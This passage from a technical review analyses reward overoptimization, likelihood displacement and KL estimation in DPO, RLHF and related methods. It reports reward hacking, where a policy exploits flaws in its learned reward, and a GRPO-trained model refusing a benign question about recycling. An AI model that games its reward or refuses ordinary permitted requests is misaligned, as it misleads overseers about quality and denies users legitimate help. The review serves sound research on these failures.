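where a and b are fitted constants. Under the first formula the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and is gone at twice that distance, or four times the KL. Under the second it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and is gone at 7.4 times the KL. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (10 nats).

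Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, so KL is a poor measure for comparing methods. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier and did not raise the gold score at a given KL. Gao and colleagues warn that this penalty result may depend on their settings.

### DPO, IPO and SLiC

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it was not obvious that it would overoptimize. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 preference pairs from TL;DR, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

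For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. With 256 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about three percentage points, so small dips could be noise, but the same rise and fall appeared in many configurations. It also appeared for DPO and SLiC with a different model (Gemma2-2B) and a dataset of conversations.

When β was small, most runs peaked in quality after about 25% of one epoch (a single pass over the data), so repeated examples can't explain the decline that followed. The peak came at about step 180, soon after the learning rate reached its full value at step 150. The exact position of the peak is uncertain because each run had only a few checkpoints.

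The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these results, with the win rate in place of the gold reward. Its error was half that of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in √KL, which is the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The curve is a useful description, but its good fit is only weak evidence about the cause.

At the same β, the 1B model moved much further from the reference policy than the 6.9B model, and its performance began to decline almost immediately. The 6.9B model was less prone to overoptimization. IPO was steadier than the other two losses and showed little or no decline at 6.9B. It also kept the KL lower at the same β, as expected from a loss with a finite target margin.

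In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the summarization experiment with Llama-3.2-3B and a gold reward model, using two epochs and three random seeds. At β = 0.01, DPO and most of its variants peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined. The exceptions were χPO and their own method, described below. The decline is therefore not limited to Pythia models or to GPT-4 as a judge, but the largest policy in either study has only 6.9 billion parameters.

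### Loss and quality

The first prediction was that loss values stop tracking quality once the pairs are well separated. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between win rate and either the loss or the accuracy, meaning the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly. IPO showed a weak relation between accuracy and win rate, but only because larger models did better on both. They measured loss and accuracy on held-out prompts, so memorization of the training pairs alone does not explain the results.

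Saturation is not a sufficient explanation either, because IPO's squared loss never flattens out, yet within each model size it predicted quality no better than DPO's loss did. A simpler explanation is that the loss depends on responses from the dataset, whereas the win rate depends on the policy's own responses. The prediction therefore held, but the experiment gives little support to the reason behind it.

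The lack of correlation may also be partly an artifact of the hump in the win rate. If the loss fell steadily with KL while the win rate rose and then fell, the correlation between loss and win rate would be near zero even though both depended closely on KL.

### Responses outside the data

The second prediction was that quality falls as the policy leaves the region the data covers. This is close to Rafailov and colleagues' own explanation, which is that a policy can move probability to responses outside the data without changing the loss, because the losses depend only on margins.

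*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024) considers a policy with a separate parameter for each response, trained on data where no response appears in more than one pair. It proves that DPO's loss approaches its minimum whenever the rejected responses' probabilities go to zero and the chosen ones keep any positive probability. Nearly all the probability can therefore end up on responses outside the data. The value of β affects how fast training reaches this outcome but does not rule it out. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) adds that if the data lacks the best responses, nothing in the loss directly raises their probability.

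These arguments establish what the loss allows, but the result of training depends on the network. Rafailov and colleagues therefore also trained a small recurrent network on short sequences, with three demonstrations and a single preference pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved a large share of the probability to sequences outside the data, and for DPO the amount varied a lot from run to run. Since IPO did this too, its steadier behavior on summaries probably comes from its smaller margins rather than better control over unseen responses.

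The rival explanation was that long training damages the model even on covered responses. The best-of-n experiments are evidence against it as a general explanation, because the gold score fell even though nobody had trained the policy. Coverage was also fairly good in those experiments, since best-of-n makes a response at most n times as likely as the reference policy does.

A more direct test uses new pairs from the current policy. According to Nguyen and colleagues, a 2024 comparison by Tang and colleagues found that methods using such pairs also overoptimize, but less than methods using a fixed dataset. This fits the prediction, but Tang and colleagues also found that neither the coverage nor the quality of the fixed data convincingly explained the difference.

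Nguyen and colleagues keep the dataset fixed but multiply each pair's loss by the product of π/π_ref for the chosen and rejected responses, with a cap on that product. Apart from the cap, this weights each pair as if the current policy had produced it. At β = 0.01, this removed the decline, and the KL leveled off at about 30 nats. They conclude that the mismatch between the data and the policy is a main source of overoptimization.

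The method may instead have worked by ending training early. When the policy makes both responses in a pair less likely, the pair's weight shrinks. The paper reports that the average ratio fell during training, and it compares the effect to early stopping. However, at β = 0.1 the method moved further from the reference policy than the other methods and still did better, which early stopping would not explain. A useful control would be ordinary DPO with a learning rate that falls on the same schedule as the weights.

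### The amount of preference data

The third prediction was that more data helps slowly. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Above that number, more data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, but they found no clean formula for the effect. Using four times as much data helped substantially, while training on the same data for four epochs instead of one made no difference.

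Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a formula from a simple model in which the responses' true rewards are independent Gaussian variables with standard deviation σ. The first half of the derivation uses the DV inequality, with the policy as P, the reference policy as Q and t(r − μ) as the critic, where μ is the average reward under the reference policy. For Gaussian rewards, the log of the average exponential is t²σ²/2. If the policy–reference KL is at most K, then

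gain in reward ≤ K/t + tσ²/2,

and the best choice of t gives σ√(2K). This explains why quality initially rises like √KL. Since the averages are exact, none of the problems with DV estimates from samples arise.

The second half is a counting argument. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and in this model they reveal nothing about any others. The best of 2M Gaussian rewards is about σ√(2 log 2M) above the average. Together, the two halves give

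gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a KL of about log(pM), moving further from the reference policy gains nothing. With 500 times as much data, a developer should therefore allow only about 6 more nats.

To test the formula, they had a 70-billion-parameter gold model label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They applied best-of-n with n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest gold reward for each number of comparisons, M. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that reward, log M 99.0%, √M 80% and M 57%. The difference between the first two is not statistically significant for that proxy, but √(log M) fits the larger proxies better when the labels are noise-free. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600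 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%.

More data helps slowly, and noise is not the only reason, because the main experiment had noise-free labels. The added pairs also didn't repeat old ones, since each increase in data brought in new prompts. But the results don't confirm the counting argument. None of the test prompts appeared in the training data, so the entire gain came from generalization, which the model represents only through p. The smallest dataset also covered just two prompts, with 300 comparisons each, so the curve may mainly reflect the variety of prompts. No experiment varied coverage or margin size, which would be necessary to test the prediction's explanation.

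Aouad and colleagues reweighted or selected responses without training a policy. *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models Using Implicit Feedback* (2025) trained policies on different amounts of preference data, though these policies generate motion instead of text. With little data, performance fell as the policy moved away from the reference. With more data, performance was better at the same KL but still fell eventually. Rafailov and colleagues did not vary dataset size, so its effect on overoptimization remains untested for DPO on language models.

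### Rival explanations

Estimation error is one of several possible causes of the hump, and they predict different things.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Too few labels | The peak moves to a higher KL as labels are added |
| Random errors in the learned reward, possibly heavy-tailed | Quality falls back toward its starting level but not below it |
| A model that cannot represent the true reward | Quality falls even with unlimited labels |
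| A misleading feature, such as length | The decline shrinks when the data no longer favors that feature |
| No constraint on unseen responses | The decline shrinks when new pairs come from the current policy |

The data experiments partly support the first explanation, since more labels improve the result at a given KL. But added labels usually bring new prompts and responses, so they also improve coverage.

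Random errors in the learned reward can make the true reward rise and then fall as optimization gets stronger. Suppose the learned reward is the true reward plus an independent error. Gao and colleagues show that if the true reward and the error are both Gaussian, the true reward keeps rising with the learned one, but more slowly. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are not especially rare, strong optimization mostly selects responses with large errors, and the true reward falls back toward its average.

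If the errors are independent of the true reward, however, the true reward cannot drop below the average. Best-of-n and the ideal KL-regularized policy both favor responses with a higher learned reward, and responses with a higher true reward are more likely to have a higher learned reward, whatever the distribution of the errors. The same goes for DPO, because every policy is the ideal KL-regularized policy for its own implicit reward. Independent errors therefore cannot explain the experiments of Huang and colleagues, in which DPO at β = 0.005 ended with a win rate of 0.5%, almost certainly far below where it started. Gao and colleagues likewise suspect that the decline in their experiments comes mainly from reward models failing on unfamiliar responses.

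Performance can fall below the starting point even without a shortage of data. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses and a policy that cannot represent the true reward. Even with unlimited Bradley–Terry labels, DPO lowers the expected reward, whereas RLHF with an accurate reward model would raise it. The result depends on how often each pair appears in the data, and the failure can occur even when the data covers every response. This kind of misspecification may partly explain why the 1B Pythia model declined first, since all three sizes had the same labels, but smaller models may also generalize worse.

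The evidence that length drives overoptimization is mixed. Rafailov and colleagues found that length explained more of the variation in implicit reward for smaller models and for policies that stayed closer to the reference. But although a length penalty changed the trade-off between KL and win rate, win rate still rose and then fell as KL increased, so length can't be the whole explanation.

### Reward-model distillation

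Experiments by Fisch and colleagues show more clearly what a misleading feature can do. In reward-model distillation, one first trains an ordinary reward model r̂ on the preference data and then fits the policy's margin to it, by minimizing the average of

(r̂(y₁) − r̂(y₂) − m(y₁, y₂))².

The targets are finite, so the policy has no incentive to push margins to infinity.

A pessimistic version uses several reward models and looks for a policy that does well even under the least favorable one. Fisch and colleagues say that this is equivalent to choosing, among the policies that match one of the reward models, the one closest to the reference. (That holds only if the set of reward models also includes their averages. If two models disagree completely, the pessimistic choice is the reference policy, which matches neither.)

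One experiment used TL;DR data relabeled by an "oracle" reward model, with training sets of 30,000 pairs selected so that the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time, depending on the set. In sets where it won at most half the time, which is less often than in the full dataset, every version of distillation beat both DPO and IPO. An ensemble of five reward models, each trained on data with a different length bias, did particularly well. An ensemble of checkpoints from a single reward model's training gave no improvement.

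The number of labels was the same throughout, so a shortage of labels cannot explain why the advantage depended on the length bias. The failure of the checkpoint ensemble suggests that the benefit came from reward models with different biases, not from pessimism itself. On a dataset of helpfulness comparisons with no added bias, the ensemble method beat the initial model 65.8% of the time, and DPO beat it 64.2% of the time.

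### Mixing preference data with on-policy rewards

Another way to limit overoptimization is to keep training on preference data while optimizing a learned reward. Haldar and colleagues (2026) build f-GRPO on GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of responses to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. f-GRPO turns this into a divergence estimate by treating above-average responses as samples from P and below-average ones as samples from Q. Their hybrid loss, f-HAL, is a weighted average of the f-GRPO loss and the general preference loss.

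With unlimited samples and suitable link functions, f-GRPO provably raises the average reward at every round until the policy produces only responses with the maximum reward. This is desirable when the reward is correct, as it can be in mathematics. If the reward is a learned proxy, the same theorem implies that the policy will eventually produce only the responses the proxy scores highest, even if it overrates them.

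The safety training used Qwen2.5 models, a dataset of compliant answers and refusals, and a separate reward model trained on general preference data. The score below is the mean of a robustness average and a utility average, each out of 100. The last three rows are averages over six divergences.

| Training method | 7B model | 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.2 | 16.8 |
| f-GRPO | 45.1 | 30.0 |
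| f-HAL, equal weights | 59.9 | 47.2 |
| Preference loss only | 58.3 | 48.4 |

Haldar and colleagues attribute GRPO's low scores to reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in its reward. For example, the 1.5B model trained with GRPO refused to explain how recycling reduces a person's carbon footprint. But blanket refusal doesn't describe the 7B model well, since 62% of one set of adversarial attacks still succeeded against it. The paper also reports only final scores, so it doesn't show whether quality fell while the learned reward was rising.

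Adding preference data to reinforcement learning clearly helped. The reinforcement learning made much less difference when added to preference data, with f-HAL ahead of the pure preference loss for four of the six divergences at 7B and two at 1.5B. The preference data was more relevant to the safety tests than the reward model's training data, which could explain f-HAL's lead over GRPO without any reward hacking. Training the reward model on the same compliance and refusal pairs would help to separate the effect of more relevant data from that of reward hacking.

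## Training experiments on instability and falling likelihoods

The fourth prediction was that losses with unbounded exponential terms train less steadily. Papers on preference training use the word "instability" for at least three problems:

- Noisy gradients: two batches of data give very different updates at the same point in training.
- Diverging ratios: the loss contains an estimated density ratio that can grow without limit, so a single response can dominate an update.
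- Drift: probability moves steadily from the responses in the data to responses outside it.

Song and Ermon's variance theorem is about noise, and drift can occur without noise. The theorem also matters for diverging ratios, because the variance of R grows exponentially with the KL divergence.

### Likelihood displacement

The best-documented kind of drift is likelihood displacement, in which the chosen responses become less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, produced it in a very simple setting, where each prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement and the answer is a single token. They first fine-tuned each model on the chosen tokens, then ran DPO on one prompt with one chosen and one rejected token. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's likelihood during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

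| Model | Preference | Probability of the chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space, "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | other spellings of "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | other spellings of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

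The largest fall in likelihood was harmless because the tokens that gained probability have the same meaning as those that lost it. But training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make it say "Yes".

Estimator variance cannot explain these results, because with a single pair every step uses the same data and the gradient has no sampling noise. IPO gave similar results, so DPO's unbounded margins are not necessary to produce them. The size of the chosen–rejected divergence doesn't explain them either, because P and Q don't overlap and the KL is infinite in every row.

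The explanation that Razin and colleagues give is geometric. A language model computes a hidden vector from the text so far and scores each possible next token by the inner product of that vector with the token's own vector. DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected one's. If the two tokens have similar meanings, most of what they share cancels, and the remainder can point toward something else. Suppose the vectors are (3, 1) for "No", (3, 2) for "Never" and (−3, −1) for "Yes". The difference between the first two is (0, −1), and a step in that direction changes the scores by −1 for "No", −2 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes". The margin improves, but "Yes" gains on both. (Training also changes the token vectors themselves, which favors "No", so the result depends on which effect is stronger.)

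For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score called CHES. They sum the hidden vectors over each response in a pair, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the chosen response's sum. Pairs with high scores contribute most to displacement. In an experiment on refusing unsafe requests, preference training cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the high-scoring pairs prevented this drop and worked better than adding a supervised term to the loss.

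### The gradient in two coordinates

Another explanation for displacement blames an imbalance in DPO's gradient. Whether there is an imbalance depends on the coordinates. With respect to log-probabilities, the derivatives of the loss −log σ(m) are

−βσ(−m) for the chosen response and +βσ(−m) for the rejected one.

These are equal and opposite. With respect to raw probabilities, they are

−βσ(−m)/π(y_c) and +βσ(−m)/π(y_r),

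so the rejected side dominates when its probability is small. Suppose β = 0.1 and both responses start with a probability of 0.1. If the rejected one falls to 10^−10 while the chosen one stays the same, its raw derivative rises from 0.5 to about 112 million. Over the same change, the derivative with respect to either log-probability falls from 0.05 to 0.011 in absolute value.

Training adjusts the network's weights, not the probabilities directly. A change in the weights that alters log π(y_r) by a small amount alters π(y_r) by that amount times π(y_r), which cancels the huge factor. For a small gradient step on one pair, the change in log π(y_c) is proportional to

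βσ(−m) × (‖g_c‖² − g_c·g_r),

where g_c and g_r are the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the weights. The chosen response becomes less likely if g_c·g_r exceeds ‖g_c‖², which is the same comparison that CHES makes with hidden vectors. This requires g_r to be longer than g_c.

The idea of an imbalance is therefore partly right. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the token scores has a length of at most 0.14 if the token's probability is 0.9, and up to 1.41 if its probability is close to zero. As training makes the rejected tokens less likely, their gradients can become longer than those of the chosen tokens, but no longer than about 1.41.

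### The 3D-properties

In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) base their analysis on the gradient with respect to raw probabilities. The three properties are a drastic drop in the probability of rejected responses, a degradation of training into merely suppressing those responses, and a dispersion of probability to unseen responses. In an appendix, they acknowledge that the gradients for individual tokens have the same scale in chosen and rejected responses.

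They also argue that reward models avoid the problem because the derivatives with respect to the two rewards are balanced. But DPO's derivatives with respect to its implicit rewards are balanced in the same way. The apparent difference comes from taking derivatives with respect to rewards for one method and raw probabilities for the other.

The toy policy is a three-layer network with four prompts and ten responses. Under DPO, the probability of the chosen responses first rose and later fell, while that of unseen responses grew. The decline must come from weights that the prompts share. If each prompt instead had its own adjustable score for each response, DPO would raise the chosen response's score, lower the rejected responses' scores and leave the others unchanged, so the chosen probability would rise at every step.

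The language-model experiments used mathematics problems and varied the source of the responses. The table gives results for Baichuan2-13B, with log-probability changes in nats per token. The larger Baichuan2-33B, trained on similar data, generated the responses treated as on-policy.

| Source of chosen responses | Source of rejected responses | Change for chosen | Change for rejected | Full marks on MATH |
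|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (before DPO) | none (before DPO) | – | – | 6.0% |
| Baichuan2-33B | Baichuan2-33B | −0.050 | −0.059 | 7.9% |
| dataset solutions | Baichuan2-33B | +0.051 | −0.306 | 4.8% |
| Baichuan2-33B | Qwen 7B | +0.068 | −0.174 | 4.3% |
| dataset solutions | Qwen 7B | +0.085 | −0.116 | 3.2% |

Yan and colleagues attribute the success of on-policy data to the slow fall in the rejected likelihood. That likelihood did fall least in the best run, but among the other three, it fell more in the better runs. The chosen likelihood fell only in the best run, and the same was true of the 33B model. A fall of 0.05 nats per token makes a 200-token response about 22,000 times less likely, so the displacement was not trivial, yet the model improved. Presumably the probability went to other good solutions.

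One of their remedies, Flex-DPO, uses a smaller β for the rejected response. With the 33B model, it raised the share of 2,000 problems that got full marks from 29.9% to 30.1%, a difference well within sampling error.

### Gradient starvation

*The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* attributes a different problem to the DV bound. Its first starvation theorem shows that if the reference policy gives a response y* zero probability, the gradient of the DV estimate has no component that would change log π(y*). The second bounds this component by 2L·π(y*), where L limits how quickly the critic changes with log π.

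The proofs assume that y* also has zero probability among both the chosen and the rejected responses, so they apply to responses that never occur in the preference data. A loss computed from the data can affect such a response only indirectly, through shared weights or because probabilities must sum to one. If each response has its own score, only the sum constraint matters, and its effect is proportional to π(y*). This is true of the DV estimate and of Jensen–Shannon losses, including MIO, which Lv and colleagues propose as a fix.

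They also say that DPO stops updating properly once a response in the data becomes very improbable, but DPO's weight on a pair, σ(−m), does not depend on the probability itself. In the Baichuan2-13B experiment, the chosen responses average −0.92 nats per token before training, so a 200-token response at that average has a probability of about 10^−80. DPO still gives its pair the full starting weight of ½.

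To support their claim, Lv and colleagues repeated the toy experiment with different starting probabilities. When the rejected responses started out very unlikely, DPO lowered the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses. This effect, called displacement, could be explained by the larger gradients of unlikely tokens. When they trained Mistral-7B, the chosen responses' implicit rewards also fell under IPO and another method, ORPO. IPO uses a squared loss with no exponential term, so the DV bound is unlikely to be the common cause.

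### Penalties that cover only the data

Displacement may also have a cause in the objective itself. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C2-DPO*, start from the RLHF objective but sum the penalty β π log(π/π_ref) only over responses in the dataset. Unseen responses are then free of any penalty, so all the remaining probability goes to the best of them. Suppose a response in the data has a reward lower than that by Δ. Setting the marginal benefit of the two equal gives

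π/π_ref = e^(−Δ/β − 1).

Every response in the data becomes at least e times less likely if some unseen response is at least as good as all of them. This is likely when the data has two responses per prompt. At β = 0.1 and Δ = 1, the factor is about 60,000. Solving for the reward and substituting it into the Bradley–Terry model gives the DPO loss again, because the new terms are the same for both responses and cancel.

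The DPO loss is therefore the same under the full penalty and under one that rewards displacement. This does not show that DPO training solves the second problem, and Asadi and colleagues themselves found that a larger β still reduced the policy–reference KL when they sampled Zephyr-7B's own responses to test prompts. Their method adds constraints on how far the probability of the chosen and rejected responses can move. It scored higher than DPO on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, with models of up to 13 billion parameters.

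Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, generalize the argument to other policy–reference divergences. If the penalty uses a function f, the margin becomes βf′(ρ_c) − βf′(ρ_r), where ρ_c and ρ_r are the values of π/π_ref for the chosen and rejected responses. They prove that the derivation works if and only if f′(t) goes to −∞ as t approaches zero, provided that f′ has a limit there. This condition guarantees that the best policy gives every response some probability, and it does not require f to be convex.

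A second proposed condition, intended to resist displacement, is that f should reach its minimum at t ≥ 1. KL doesn't meet this condition, because its function, t log t, has its minimum at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. The function behind χPO also fails, with a minimum at about 0.57.

This second condition does not identify a kind of loss, because adding a multiple of (t − 1) to f moves the minimum of f without changing the divergence or the margin. For example, KL can also be written with f(t) = t log t − t + 1, which has its minimum at t = 1 and meets both conditions, and the resulting loss is still DPO.

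SquaredPO, the loss they recommend, uses f(t) = (log t)²/2, so the margin is

β log(ρ_c)/ρ_c − β log(ρ_r)/ρ_r.

SquaredPO may reduce displacement for a simpler reason, because it saturates sooner. Suppose β = 0.1 and the chosen response keeps its original probability. A margin of 2.3 then requires making the rejected response 10 billion times less likely under DPO, but only ten times less likely under SquaredPO. Likewise, when the penalty is restricted to the data, a response with Δ = 1 becomes 60,000 times less likely under KL and 5.7 times less likely under SquaredPO's f.

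Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR for four epochs. They report that SquaredPO reduced displacement and overoptimization while performing competitively with DPO. Comparing the two losses at the same distance from the reference policy would show whether the shape of f matters beyond the early saturation.

### Density ratios that diverge

The link between estimation theory and training is much closer for methods that put a density ratio directly into the loss. Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, assume that the reference policy is a mixture of the two response distributions,

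π_ref = αP + (1 − α)Q,

with the same share α for every prompt. Their method, DDRO, aims to make the policy equal to P. Putting π in place of P and solving for the ratio gives an estimate R̂ of P/Q, with

1/R̂ = (π_ref/π − α)/(1 − α).

The loss is then

E_P[log(1 + 1/R̂)] + E_Q[log(1 + R̂)].

This is BCO's classification loss with a different critic, so its minimum is again ln 4 − 2 JS(P, Q).

The weakness is easiest to see at α = ½, where R̂ = ρ/(2 − ρ). R̂ becomes infinite at ρ = 2, when the policy gives a response twice its reference probability. The loss for a rejected response is −log(1 − ρ/2), and its derivative with respect to log π equals R̂. The derivative is 1 at the start of training, 19 at ρ = 1.9 and 199 at ρ = 1.99, and the loss is undefined above ρ = 2. A 200-token response doubles in probability if the log-probabilities of its tokens rise by an average of only 0.0035 nats.

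Song and Ermon's variance inequality applies directly to training here. At the ideal policy, R̂ equals R, so the weights on rejected responses have a variance of at least e^KL − 1. The variance is 7.1 in the 90-against-10 example and 97 in the 99-against-1 example.

As expected, gradient spikes made the plain DDRO loss unstable, so Higuchi and Suzuki passed each of its two terms through log σ, as Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026) explain in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*. The change limits the gradient, but the proof that the policy converges to P no longer applies. When each response is considered separately, the altered loss sends R̂ to infinity if the true R exceeds 2 and to zero if R is below ½. It therefore exaggerates preferences, which is consistent with the large changes in log-probability that Takahashi and colleagues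 observed when they trained with it.

Their own method, RDRO, uses a standard remedy from the literature on ratio estimation, which is to compare P with a mixture of P and Q instead of with Q alone. The relative ratio P/(αP + (1 − α)Q) can never exceed 1/α. Under the mixture assumption it equals P/π_ref, so the model of it is simply π/π_ref. With T = log(π/π_ref), the loss is

E_P[(1 + α) log(1 + e^T) − T] + (1 − α) E_Q[log(1 + e^T)].

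The derivative with respect to log π is (1 + α)σ(T) − 1 for a chosen response and (1 − α)σ(T) for a rejected one. Both stay between −1 and 1. Training raises the probability of a chosen response until it is 1/α times its probability under the reference policy, and lowers it beyond that point. If a chosen response becomes less likely, the gradient pushes its probability up more strongly, so the loss directly opposes displacement. At α = ½, the loss is the MIO loss with β = 1, which Lv and colleagues derived using mutual information.

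Both methods are consistent, meaning that with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the loss is lowest only when π = P on the chosen responses. This requires no model of how people choose, but it relies on the mixture assumption, which limits how much a policy can improve. No response can become more than 1/α times as likely as under the reference, so the KL divergence between the target and the reference is at most ln(1/α), or 0.69 nats at α = ½.

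For finite data, the papers bound the average of (π − P)² over P, with a term that shrinks like one over the square root of the number of samples. DDRO's bound also contains 1/m², where m is the smallest nonzero probability that P assigns to any response. For long text, m might be 10^−80, which makes the bound useless. RDRO's bound lacks this factor. But when every response has a tiny probability, (π − P)² is close to zero for almost any policy, including the untrained one, so we could learn little from even a tight bound.

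Takahashi and colleagues trained four models on two datasets. UF-G has either a good or a bad response for each prompt, and MIX-14K has both. For two of the models, the table shows the length-adjusted percentage of AlpacaEval prompts on which a judge preferred the model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's.

| Method | Qwen-3B, UF-G | Llama-8B, UF-G | Qwen-3B, MIX-14K | Llama-8B, MIX-14K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
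| KTO | 7.9 | 9.3 | 8.2 | 13.9 |
| DDRO, stabilized | 7.9 | 15.7 | 8.5 | 17.3 |
| RDRO | 8.9 | 17.3 | 8.8 | 17.1 |
| DPO | – | – | 12.4 | 16.0 |

RDRO was significantly better than DDRO for both Llama models on UF-G and about equal to it on MIX-14K. DPO, which uses the pairing, did much better than RDRO on the Qwen models and worse on the Llama ones. Because RDRO was compared with stabilized DDRO, the results show that a bounded ratio is at least as good as the ad hoc fix. This remains the clearest case of a known estimator defect and its usual remedy both carrying over to language models.

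### Measuring gradient noise

Takahashi and colleagues also plotted gradient norms while training Llama-8B. RDRO had larger norms than KTO and stabilized DDRO. They argue that stability should instead mean avoiding explosions and excessive movement away from the reference. That is reasonable, but a gradient norm does not measure noise. It is the length of a single batch's gradient, which may be large because the gradients of all the examples point in similar directions.

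Yan and colleagues compared DPO with reward-model training on the same data and found that DPO's accuracy on held-out pairs fluctuated more. Noisy gradients could cause this, but so could larger effective steps. The variances Lv and colleagues report come from a simulation with Gaussian variables.

A direct test would freeze a language model partway through training, compute the gradient on many random batches, and divide the gradient's variance by the squared length of its average. Repeating this for several losses at the same checkpoint would separate noise from differences in step size. There is little reason to expect an exponential effect for DPO, because its weights are bounded. But the noise should grow rapidly as the chosen and rejected responses move apart for losses whose weights contain R̂, such as unstabilized DDRO.

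## Experiments on estimating the KL penalty in RLHF

RLHF explicitly estimates a divergence at every training step, in the penalty β KL(π ‖ π_ref). Researchers can therefore test how a biased or noisy estimate affects a model without first arguing that the loss is an estimator. The density ratio is also known, so the estimate needs no critic. However, the KL is an average over every possible response, and developers have only a few samples to estimate it from.

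### Three estimates from one sample

Draw a response y from the policy and let r = π_ref(y)/π(y). (In this section r is always this ratio and never a reward.) Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three estimates of KL(π ‖ π_ref):

k1 = −log r, k2 = (log r)²/2, k3 = r − 1 − log r.

k1 is the log ratio from the definition of KL, so it is unbiased, but it is negative for any response that the policy has made less likely. k2 is never negative, but it is biased, because its average is a different f-divergence that is close to the KL only when the two policies are similar. k3 adds r − 1 to k1. The average of r over the policy's responses is exactly 1, so the addition causes no bias, and it tends to offset k1's errors because r is large when k1 is low.

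Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of Gaussians. At a true KL of 0.005 nats, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.42 times for k2 and k3. At 0.5 nats, the ratios were much closer (2.0, 1.73 and 1.70), but k2 overestimated the KL by 25% on average. k3 therefore looked like the best choice, and *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces its use in GRPO to this result.

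The advantage disappears when the policies are far apart. k3 contains the ratio r, so Song and Ermon's inequality applies to it, with π_ref as P and π as Q. The variance of r is at least e^{KL(π_ref ‖ π)} − 1, which is about 22,000 when the divergence is 10 nats. k1 avoids this problem because it contains only the logarithm of r.

*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) compares k1 and k3 on a GPT-2 model trained with DPO to write positive film reviews. Averaged over 512 prompts with one sample each, k1 gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, and k3 gave 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54. In theory k3 is unbiased, and Amini and colleagues attribute the gap to numerical instability. Undersampling, which also makes the DV estimate fail, is another possible explanation. The gap of 0.48 means that r averaged 0.52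 in their samples instead of 1, as happens when the rare responses with enormous ratios hardly ever appear.

### Why an unbiased value can have a biased gradient

Training uses the gradient of the penalty and not its value. A change in the policy affects the average of an estimate in two ways: it changes the estimate for each response, and it changes how often each response appears. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, point out that differentiating the estimate as a loss captures only the change in the estimates, because automatic differentiation treats the sampled responses as fixed. On fresh samples from the policy, the expected gradients are

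- k1: E_π[∇log π] = 0,
- k2: E_π[−log r · ∇log π] = ∇KL(π ‖ π_ref),
- k3: E_π[(1 − r) ∇log π] = ∇KL(π_ref ‖ π).

When used as a loss, k1 applies no penalty, even though it is an unbiased estimator of the KL. k2 is biased but gives the correct gradient. k3 gives the gradient of the KL with the two distributions swapped.

The alternative is to subtract β times the estimate from each response's reward. Reinforcement learning then makes heavily penalized responses less frequent, but its gradient accounts only for changes in how often each response appears. For k1 this is the whole gradient of KL(π ‖ π_ref), while for k3 it is ∇KL(π ‖ π_ref) − ∇KL(π_ref ‖ π).

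Suppose the reference policy produces A and B equally often, and the trained policy produces A 90% of the time. The true KL is 0.368 nats. The gradients below are with respect to the log odds of A, and a positive gradient means the penalty pulls the probability of A back toward 50%.

| Estimate | Value for A | Value for B | Average | Standard deviation | Gradient as a loss | Gradient in the reward |
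|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 | 0.659 | 0 | 0.198 |
| k2 | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 | 0.337 | 0.198 | −0.101 |
| k3 | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 | 0.674 | 0.400 | −0.202 |

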